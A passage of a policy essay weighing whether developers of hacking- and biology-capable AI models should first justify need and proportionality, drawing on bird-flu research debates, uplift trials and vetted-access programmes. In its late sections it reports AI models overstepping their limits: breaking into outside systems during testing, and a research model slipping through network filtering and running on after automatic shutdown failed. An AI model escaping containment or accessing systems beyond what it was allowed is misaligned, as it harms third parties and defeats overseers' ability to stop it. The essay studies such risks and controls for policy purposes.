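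The argument also justifies too much, because somebody could learn to defend against almost any weapon by building it first. A virologist could use the same reasoning to justify making every dangerous virus that nature might one day produce. The argument also never stops applying, because once defenders have caught up with one model, the next and more dangerous one gives them a new reason to hurry. The first developer to build a capability also creates the first copy that attackers can steal.

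### Rivals will build it anyway

Rivals will often build a capability anyway. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. OpenAI announced Astra four months later.

But this does not show that anyone needs the developer's own model. If a rival will soon sell a similar one, the hospitals may be able to use that instead, which makes the developer's version less necessary. The argument can show that one more model would add little danger to a world that already has several, but the developer should make that point when discussing proportionality.

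The argument supports a claim of need only if the rival's model would not meet the aim. For example, the rival might refuse to serve hospitals or sell them a model too insecure to use safely. The developer would have to name the rival, estimate when its model will be ready and how capable it will be, and explain why defenders could not rely on it. If the developer says its own model would be a safer replacement, it should also have evidence that customers would switch.

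Without such evidence, every developer could argue that its rivals would build the capability anyway, and a reviewer could never refuse anyone. That prediction can also be self-fulfilling, since companies hurry partly because they expect their rivals to hurry. A reviewer could avoid this problem by asking each developer to justify its plan as if its rivals had to pass the same test. This would be realistic only if the rule covered most of the companies able to build such a model. Even if a refusal delayed the capability by only six months, defenders could use that time to repair software.

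### Building a dangerous model to measure the danger

Sometimes a developer makes a model more dangerous to find out how dangerous it could become. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, so by testing only the released version, a developer would learn little about what a determined attacker could turn it into.

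In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a large budget, though not enough to train a comparable model from scratch. Overall, these versions did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold in both areas.

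OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and agreed that the altered versions had not reached "High". On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, but OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

This is a fairly good case of need because OpenAI had a specific decision to make, and the obvious safer method, testing the model as it was, could have missed the danger. The study still had limits. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models. Most of their biology tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Attackers may also later find better training methods than OpenAI had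 in 2025.

A reviewer could also ask why OpenAI wanted to publish the weights. The study was necessary only because the company was considering it, so if the release had no good justification, neither did the dangerous versions. Before training started, the reviewer could also ask what result would stop the release, because a developer that would go ahead whatever it found does not need the measurement to make its decision.

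Casadevall and colleagues' defence of the flu experiments is also an argument about measurement, because the scientists made a dangerous virus to learn whether one was possible. Like the previous argument, it would justify too much. People can nearly always learn more about a danger by creating a worse version of it, so a developer could use this argument to justify training the most dangerous model it could.

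A developer that says it must build a dangerous model to measure what it can do should have to show that it could not get the answer from existing models, smaller models or forecasts. Often it may just need a better test. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit-writing was hard enough to show what the model could do. Within about a month, outside researchers had produced two harder tests, and Anthropic used them to measure the model it already had. If a developer does have to build a more dangerous version, that need ends once it has the result. It could not then justify selling an exploit-writing model to hospitals by saying it had once needed to measure one.

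## Weighing the benefit against the risk

A developer that has shown it needs a dangerous capability still has to show proportionality, meaning that the benefit outweighs the harm. Careful people can reach opposite answers because they have to guess at the most important figures. When two epidemiologists and a virologist estimated how likely the bird flu experiments were to start an outbreak, their results differed by a factor of about 40 million. A rule requiring proportionality therefore also has to specify which side loses when nobody can settle the figures.

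### The basic comparison

A reviewer compares the benefit a capability would add with the expected harm it would add:

added benefit − (added probability of harm × size of the harm)

If the result is positive, the capability is worth having. "Added" means beyond what defenders and attackers can already do without the capability. Multiplying a loss's probability by its size gives the average loss over many similar gambles, so a 1% chance of losing $20 billion counts as a loss of $200 million.

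Suppose the developer in the running example has narrowed its plan to specialists who test old hospital scanners, and a reviewer agrees that nothing less dangerous would be enough. The figures here are invented. The specialists would prevent $300 million of losses over the next two years with existing tools and $500 million with the exploit-writing model, so the model adds $200 million of benefit.

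The main danger is that someone steals the model and uses it to attack hospitals across the country, which would cost $20 billion. Without the model, the chance of such an attack over two years is 5%. If the model raises that to 5.5%, the added expected harm is 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million. The developer passes because the expected benefit exceeds that harm by $100 million.

If the model raises the chance to 6.5%, the expected harm is $300 million and the developer fails by $100 million. The developer fails whenever the added chance exceeds one percentage point. Both 5.5% and 6.5% are reasonable guesses, and no reviewer could determine by experiment which is right, because attacks on this scale happen too rarely for anyone to measure their frequency.

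Either side can easily cheat in this calculation by using totals instead of the amounts the model adds. A critic could blame the model for the whole 5.5% and get an expected harm of $1.1 billion, while the developer could claim the whole $500 million of benefit. Developers who say that rivals will build the capability anyway often make the subtler mistake of lowering the added risk but not the added benefit.

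### Two estimates of the risk from bird flu research

The best-documented attempt at such a calculation concerns the experiments that made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets. Two months after the US government paused funding, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) published an estimate in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. The next month, Fouchier published a far lower one in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*.

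| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that a laboratory worker catches the virus | 0.2% | Less than 0.0001% |
| Chance that the infection then spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of both, per laboratory per year | 0.01% to 0.1% | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

Lipsitch and Inglesby started from accident records. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported four infections among their workers over 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year. Simulations and simpler models suggested a 5% to 60% chance that one such infection would spread out of control.

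They then estimated how many people would die. Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was about seven billion when they wrote. They assumed the virus would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. The higher rate comes from recorded human cases of H5N1, and the lower one allows for the virus having become much milder. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The paper gives 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower number looks like a mistake, since it fits neither the inputs nor the final result, which is an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for every year one laboratory does this work.

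Fouchier objected that average accident rates were a poor guide to the risk at his laboratory in Rotterdam. None of the infections in the American records involved a virus, so he started from a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 worker-years. He divided this by ten to account for his laboratory's airtight cabinets, its training, and its rule that people handle animals in pairs, then by about three for vaccination and by five for antiviral drugs. For ten workers, that gave less than one infection in a million years.

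He made even larger reductions to the chance of spread. He divided it by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers should give off less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine them, and by two because the engineered viruses spread less easily than pandemic flu.

Three round numbers, one factor of 10 and two factors of 100, account for a factor of 100,000 in the difference between the two estimates. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well each safety measure worked, and said he had assumed at least a factor of 10 for the laboratory's precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called that factor arbitrary. They thought vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, and only if someone noticed the infection in time.

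They also pointed out that a record of no infections does not show that the rate is close to zero. With no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15% a year, not much below their own figure.

Fouchier also multiplied the effects of his safety measures together as if each failed independently of the others. Quarantine and antiviral drugs both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine cannot reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten, however strict it is. Neither measure helps if the virus infects someone outside the laboratory. In three recent accidents at the CDC, staff sent out dangerous material because they thought it was harmless or did not know what was in it.

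Fouchier had some good objections too. The 60% death rate may be much too high, because people with mild H5N1 often don't see a doctor, and a virus adapted to ferrets may not spread well among people. But his final figure is hard to believe, because the chance that he overlooked some way for the virus to escape is surely greater than one in 33 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is more useful as a warning, but the top of their range is 700 times the bottom, which makes it hard to weigh against the benefit.

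Lipsitch and Inglesby's best argument is that if ferret viruses are often harmless to people, the experiments are less risky but also worse at showing which wild viruses to worry about. Suppose only one experiment in four produces a virus that is dangerous to people. The risk falls to a quarter, which they still considered exceptionally high, and three out of four warnings given to health officials based on the experiments would be about the wrong virus.

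The same check works for AI. If a developer says its model's exploits rarely work on real hospital networks, it should also lower its estimate of how much those exploits would help the people testing the networks.

### What the Gryphon study could not settle

NIH had also asked Gryphon Scientific to estimate the absolute risk of an accident, but Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that they could only estimate how much an experiment raised or lowered the risk compared with work on natural strains.

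The missing data was mostly about human error, which they found to be the main cause of accidents. For example, they estimated that a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. But they found only one set of human error data from biological laboratories, and it concerned animal bites. For everything else they borrowed error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

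The relative figures were still informative. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) told the government's advisers that making bird flu more transmissible among people could significantly raise the risk of a pandemic, while none of the other changes the team studied would. The team also made rough estimates for some experiments. Changing a recent seasonal flu strain so that people's immune systems no longer recognise it makes an outbreak two to three times more likely to escape control and might cause ten times as many deaths, so the risk rises 20 to 30 times.

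A reviewer then has to ask whether 20 or 30 times a small risk is too much. In January 2016, Gryphon compared modified viruses with the 1918 flu, which it treated as the most dangerous natural strain. By February it had accounted for the immunity people had gained from the related 2009 pandemic, and it ranked the 1957 flu as the most dangerous instead. Casagrande called any choice of comparison strain arbitrary. He said the ratios could help decide whether a laboratory needed more safety measures, but not whether the risk was worth the benefit.

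Gryphon described the benefits in words. It called experiments that make flu viruses grow faster "uniquely critical" for producing enough vaccine. Experiments that make animal flu viruses more transmissible help officials judge which ones might cause a pandemic, although Gryphon found that other kinds of data contribute more. It did not estimate how many lives either kind of research would save, so a reviewer had no figure for the benefits to compare with the risk ratio.

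A draft of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) said that some studies should not be done because their potential benefits do not justify the risks. It left particular experiments to case-by-case review, in which scientific merit would be central but legal, ethical and public health concerns would also count.

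### How much risk AI models add

Researchers can directly measure part of the risk that an AI model adds. In an uplift trial, they compare people who can use the model with people who have only existing resources, such as the internet.

Results from biology trials have varied considerably with the task. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, participants wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those with access to the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those without it. These figures are Anthropic's own, and they measure only the written plans.

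*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Four people with AI models completed the core tasks (about 5%), compared with five people with only the internet (about 7%). With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with AI models did somewhat better on most of the individual steps.

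Both trials used models from 2025, which are much weaker than the best models now. A reviewer would also need to know how many people might try to make a weapon, and no trial can measure that. If uplift doubles the chance of success, the added risk may be small when the people helped would almost certainly have failed anyway, but it could be very large when they are a skilled group with money and a laboratory.

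The strongest evidence on hacking comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and the institute did not plant a way in, although it usually does in such tests. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

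Comparing the new model with an earlier one is more useful for measuring what the new capability adds. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The AI Security Institute's previous network was easier, and Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

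These results do not give the probability of an attack on a real company. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute also switched off OpenAI's safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the model. They are more relevant to theft of the model's weights, because a thief could remove the safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

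Tests on real software and hardware show a smaller jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that success on the company's "Hard" challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of its "Elite" challenges.

A reviewer also has to decide how long the added risk lasts. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. It later measured a narrower gap, but cautioned that open-weight models might not match the more recent jumps as quickly. Once open-weight models catch up with a model, a stolen copy of it gives criminals little they could not download. In the scanner example, the reviewer should therefore count both the added harm and the added benefit over months instead of two years.

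### How much benefit AI models add

Most figures on the benefits come from companies that sell the models. OpenAI's count of more than 70,000 fixed findings, for example, does not show how many of those flaws an attacker could have used, or how many the software's developers would soon have found anyway. Fixing ten serious flaws that nobody else would have found could do more good than fixing thousands of minor ones.

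HAWK provides a better case for the benefit. It is a method for making digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. Its designers wanted it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and it was a candidate to become an American standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack.

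Anthropic says the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher who guided the model had studied theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Human reviewers had examined HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. Leiden University helped develop HAWK, and its *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also credits the AI model with helping to find the weakness. Anthropic published code that demonstrates the attack, so others can check that part of its account.

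Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its designers could respond to the flaw before any bank or browser relied on the method. That makes the discovery unusually valuable relative to its risk. The benefit came from the same capability to attack that created the risk, since a model that could only repair software would not have found a flaw in the mathematics.

The model's contribution to this benefit is harder to estimate. The standards competition exists to find such weaknesses, and it had exposed others before. A laptop could break one earlier candidate, SIKE, in an hour. Human experts might have found the flaw before anyone adopted HAWK, in which case the model saved them some time. If they would have missed it until millions of devices used HAWK, the discovery was worth far more than $100,000. A reviewer would have to guess how likely each outcome was.

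Counting discoveries isn't a reliable way to measure the benefit either, because their quality varies. Anthropic announced a second result on the same day, an attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. The attack has no practical effect on the full version. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, judged the two results very different in quality. The time researchers spend checking a result can also offset some of its benefit. Mythos Preview took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

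### Who has to prove what

In the scanner example, nobody can prove whether the model adds half a percentage point of risk or one and a half, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer can go ahead if critics have to prove that the harm outweighs the benefit, but it has to stop if it must prove that the benefit outweighs the harm.

Lipsitch and his co-authors put the burden of proof on the researchers. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, they hold that creating potential pandemic viruses is unjustified unless an objective, quantitative analysis shows otherwise. An opinion article in Scientific American added that society had never before knowingly accepted risks of this size for the sake of experiments.

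One reason to treat AI developers the same way is that a reviewer can later approve a model they wrongly refused, but nobody can recall stolen weights. Suppose the reviewer thinks 0.5 and 1.5 points equally likely. Approving the scanner model now would be worth nothing on average, because the possible gain and loss are both $100 million. Suppose also that six months of further testing would show which figure is right, and that benefits and risks build up evenly over the two years. If the reviewer waits and approves only a model with the lower risk, there is an even chance of gaining $75 million. Waiting is therefore worth $37.5 million on average, but a delay in which nobody learns anything would have no such advantage.

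Developers also have information that outsiders lack, such as which tasks they rewarded during training, how well they protect the weights and what their unpublished tests found. An outsider who had to prove the danger would need this information and could not get it without the developer's help. But the developer has a stake in the answer, as Fouchier did when he assessed his own laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no personal stake to direct the assessment. So a developer should have to produce the evidence, and someone else should choose the assumptions and do the calculation.

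Another reason is that other people bear most of the risk. If the scanner developer is worth $5 billion, it could lose no more than that, even if a court ordered it to pay for the $20 billion attack. With an added risk of 1.5 percentage points, its expected loss is only $75 million, so it would make money if the hospitals paid it $100 million. The public as a whole would lose $100 million on average, and the patients harmed in an attack might never have used a hospital that bought the model.

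The main objection in principle is that requiring justification restricts freedom of research. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research shall be free of constraint, and Ruschemeier's view that anyone who wants a ban must justify it is in the same tradition. Scientists don't normally have to prove that a question is worth asking, and a reviewer who can demand proof could use that power against research that is merely unpopular. The objection is strong when the danger is what people might learn. It is weaker when the work itself could injure people who never agreed to take part, and weaker still when a company is building a product. For example, freedom to study how hospital networks fail does not obviously include freedom to build a machine that can disable them all.

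Refusals also cause harm that is easy to overlook. If the scanner model really adds only half a point of risk, refusing it costs the public $100 million, as much as approving it would if it added 1.5 points. Some hospitals would suffer attacks that the specialists could have prevented. Newspapers would blame a reviewer who had approved a model that was later stolen, but nobody would trace a delayed diagnosis to a refusal two years earlier. Reviewers would therefore tend to be too cautious, and putting the burden of proof on developers would make this worse.

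General research is especially hard to defend in advance. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic could hardly have promised to find a flaw in HAWK. A reviewer who accepted only specific, quantified benefits would have counted this one as zero. Lipsitch and Inglesby had a partial answer. They agreed that dangerous experiments might have unforeseeable benefits, but said the same was true of whatever research the money would otherwise fund. The possibility of such benefits is therefore a reason to do science in general, but not a reason to choose dangerous research over other research.

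That works well when a funder is choosing between two flu projects. It also works for a developer choosing between rewarding exploits and rewarding repairs, since either might lead to surprises. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model, which may have no safer substitute with the same range of uses. Anthropic could still have named a type of benefit, such as finding weaknesses in proposed ciphers before anyone relied on them. A reviewer could have given that some weight without knowing which cipher would fail.

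A reasonable compromise would divide the burden of proof. Whoever wants to restrict a capability would first have to show a plausible route to large-scale harm, with evidence such as the Zero Energy results. Most university research and most small models would never meet that test, so their developers would not have to justify them. Given such evidence, the developer would have to show that the benefit exceeded the expected harm across the range of plausible estimates, not just at the one it preferred.

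The scanner developer would fail that test at first, because the added risk could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 points and the model stops being worthwhile above one. But if the developer halved the added risk through better security and a shorter list of users, the range would fall to between 0.25 and 0.75 points, and the benefit would outweigh the harm throughout.

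## Restricting who may use a capability instead of whether it is built

A developer can build a dangerous model without justifying it first, and then allow only approved people to use it for approved purposes. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this with models that write exploits. Security professionals have to explain why they need the capability, although no law required the companies to explain why they built it. The approach works fairly well when the model runs on the developer's own computers and the danger comes from customers. It does little if someone steals the model or if the model escapes the developer's control during training.

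### One model under two names

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released a single underlying model as two products, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Any paying customer can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

The safeguards include classifiers, programs that check requests for signs of danger. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Opus 4.8 is a sensible choice for the cybersecurity requests because it is much worse at hacking than Opus 5. Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

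A classifier has trouble telling defenders from attackers, because a hospital's security tester and a criminal can send the same request. Suppose 1,000 people ask for an exploit for the same flaw, and 20 of them are criminals. Refusing everyone stops the criminals but also blocks 980 testers. If the company instead checks who people are and where they work, and as a result approves 90% of the testers and 5% of the criminals, then 882 testers get the exploit, 98 are wrongly refused, and one criminal gets through. Any vetting system makes both kinds of mistake. Whether the result is acceptable depends mostly on how much harm that one criminal could do.

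### What applicants have to show

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, as of the autumn of 2026:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
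| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, including writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None |

All applicants describe their security work and how they will use the model. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must also attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

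In the running example, ordinary hospital security staff would probably get Defense Access, which lets them check reported flaws. The specialists who test old scanners would need Red Team Access. If their employer were a small firm without a recognised accreditation, it would have to show that it had been registered for at least a year and employed at least two certified testers. It would also need public information about its services and recent evidence of its work, such as a client reference.

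The firm would then need a second approval because it works for clients. Its staff would operate the model, and the hospital would receive only the finished report. Anthropic approves each service separately, so the firm could not use the same approval to sell another service. This resembles purpose limitation, except that a contract with the developer sets the limit.

Anthropic applies a kind of necessity test to users. Applicants for Specialized Access, such as people who test power grids, must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access, which is less dangerous. Anthropic reviews their applications with the US government. Before training the model, Anthropic did not have to show that a less dangerous one would be inadequate.

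OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added levels for people who gave further proof that they were defenders. On OpenAI's application form, organisations identify themselves, explain how they plan to use the access and sign attestations. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals go through a government ID check and must log in with a physical security key. The key makes it harder for a thief to take over an approved account.

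The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on its GPT-6 Sol and Luna models for approved Blue users but keeps the standard safeguards on the more dangerous Astra unless the user has Red access. An organisation with Red access needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, and can connect to it only from approved network addresses.

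Approved users still face some restrictions. Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data at all levels. In a September letter to a member of its programme, Anthropic (2026) said it would keep blocking ransomware development whatever the member's status. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

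### From a few organisations to individual applicants

Anthropic started with a much shorter list. In April 2026, its Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure important software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had warned, in a draft blog post it accidentally made public, of coming models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

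Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had only recently considered such a model too disruptive for any existing safeguards. But Fable 5's safeguards blocked the public from using its hacking skills, which were its most dangerous capability.

In August, Anthropic let customers on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 to scan their own code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when users can talk to a model directly, because a malicious user can try to steer it. The scanner gives customers a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they cannot ask the model for an exploit. A hospital, for example, could get much of the benefit without anyone there having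 access to a hacking tool.

By October, independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software could apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos models, if they had a passport and a paid account. Six months earlier, Anthropic had limited access to Mythos models to a small group of organisations it chose.

OpenAI has widened access too. It first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to American and British government institutes for testing, and announced this with a list of companies in the programme. In June, it let security firms such as Cisco, IBM and CrowdStrike build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their products, but the firms' customers could not use the model directly. By then it had also agreed partnerships with seven governments or groups of institutions, including Japan, Germany and the EU. OpenAI argues that defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few".

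Both companies widened access on purpose. Anthropic says Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to repair flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. A short list of users is therefore a poor justification for training a model. If a reviewer had approved Mythos Preview in the spring because only a few well-protected organisations would use it, that reason would no longer have held by the autumn. The developer should also have to justify each major expansion of access.

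### Who gets through and who gets blocked

There is little public evidence about how often approved users misuse these models. The companies hold the relevant records, and even those could miss a careful attacker, who would try to look like a tester. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that vetting works.

Wrongful exclusion is easier to see. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block permitted work, and its September letter included a form for contesting such mistakes. It also changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to "substantially" reduce false positives, which suggests the original version blocked a lot of harmless work.

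OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access after correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised for the error and told them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. The fault may have let in people who should have failed the check, so some removals may have been right, but legitimate researchers still had to go through verification twice. According to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, researchers also reported losing access around the time of OpenAI's August pause, though it is unclear how many did. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

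The rules themselves exclude some people. An independent researcher cannot get Red Team Access from Anthropic, however skilled, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. A hospital in an excluded region has to use weaker tools, although the criminals who attack it could be anywhere.

### Judging real uses

The best argument for restricting use is that a developer knows far more once the model exists. The developer can measure what the model does and ask individual applicants what they want it for. A reviewer who judges a training run in advance has to guess at both the benefit and the danger, and by refusing the run might prevent an unforeseen discovery such as the flaw in HAWK.

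Access rules can also allow one use of a capability and block another. Anthropic can let a firm attack a hospital's scanners with the hospital's permission and refuse someone who wants to attack them without it. Blocking the model before training would deny it to both. If Anthropic learns that it approved the wrong firm, it can end that firm's access the same day, though it can't take back exploits the firm has already copied.

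OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited use of a model built for long tasks by the company's own staff exposed new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". This is a good reason to release models gradually, but the failures happened inside the company, where rules about outside customers offer no protection.

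Users' applications for access could also help a developer justify its next model. Anthropic says that Red Team reviews are taking longer than planned because of high demand, so many organisations evidently want a model that can attack. Need is harder to show, but a developer could ask these organisations which tasks they had failed to do with existing models. It could then give their answers to a reviewer before training a stronger model.

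### When the danger starts before release

In January 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The paper described three ways a model could harm the public before its developer released it: thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly even during training. METR argued that testing just before release makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it.

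Access programmes offer almost no protection once a model is stolen, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without identity checks, classifiers or monitoring. METR notes that a company can stop customers from misusing a model by switching off their access, but a trained model remains a risk as long as someone could steal it. Training is therefore harder to reverse than release through a hosted service.

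Access rules can help stop employees from misusing a dangerous model. A company can limit how many of its staff may use the model and record what they do with it. But the company enforces these rules itself, so they are unlikely to stop its own leaders from misusing the model.

Events in 2026 showed that METR was right to worry about models acting on their own. Besides the OpenAI models that compromised Hugging Face, Anthropic models entered outside systems without permission during testing after someone mistakenly gave them internet access, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported that a model Meta was still developing also hacked an outside system because a testing company had misconfigured its environment.

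In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. The company said in its August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It isolated its training systems more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

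These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

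OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It abandoned that model's training run and planned a new one with better alignment. The pause ended on 1 October. In its November overview of how it manages risk, OpenAI says that frontier training now has no live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

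The model seems to have done little harm, and the monitoring worked well until the shutdown failed. But a model with Astra's hacking skills could do a lot of damage in two and a half hours. Vetting customers could not have helped, because the model had no customers.

A justification of need might not have prevented the escape either. OpenAI could have had an excellent reason to train the model and still left a gap in its filter. METR mostly recommends safety measures, such as testing models earlier, forecasting their capabilities, protecting the weights, and not building models that existing safeguards cannot handle. METR does not ask developers to show that anyone needs the model. But it does show that other people start to bear the risk during training, so release is too late for a company to first ask whether the benefit is worth that risk.

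OpenAI partly accepts this in its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

### Choosing between limits on use and limits on development

Limits on use work best for moderately dangerous hacking skills in a model the developer hosts. Many people have a legitimate use for such skills, defenders can often fix the flaw an exploit depends on, and the developer can watch for misuse. A stolen copy also adds less danger if other companies already offer similar models. GPT-5.5 fits this description fairly well now that stronger models exist. Requiring a full justification before training another model of that strength would probably not be worth the burden.

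The case for limiting development is much stronger when a model could attack well-defended networks on its own. Such a model can cause harm during training and would be very valuable to a thief. A reviewer should ask what the capability is for before the developer trains the model to have it, even if only ten approved specialists will use the finished model.

Biology needs more caution than hacking even when the developer hosts the model. One wrongly approved person could help start an epidemic, and nobody can protect people from a new virus as quickly as a developer can patch a browser. Developers can also leave out some specialised knowledge of viruses with little effect on a model's other abilities. It makes sense to leave this knowledge out by default and ask the developer to name the researchers who need it. Anthropic's programme for life scientists could then give those researchers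 access to a separate model that has it, or to a removable module if that method works at full scale.

Vetting customers is least useful for models that automate AI research. The developer's own staff are likely to be the first and heaviest users, so the company would be approving its own use.

The method of release can matter as much as the capability. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control who uses the model, or recall the copies if a dangerous skill is discovered later. Under a rule requiring justification, it would have to justify the capability for everyone who might download the model, including criminals. If it could justify the capability only for a few specialists, it should host the model instead, so that it can limit access to them.

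A rule could also combine both approaches. Before training, the scanner developer would name the kinds of specialist who need its model and what they will do with it. After training, access controls would enforce that statement. These controls would not protect the hospitals from the theft that made up most of the risk in the earlier calculation. A shorter list of users gives thieves fewer accounts to hijack, but keeping the weights from being stolen depends on the developer's own security.

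## How laws that demand proof of need have worked elsewhere

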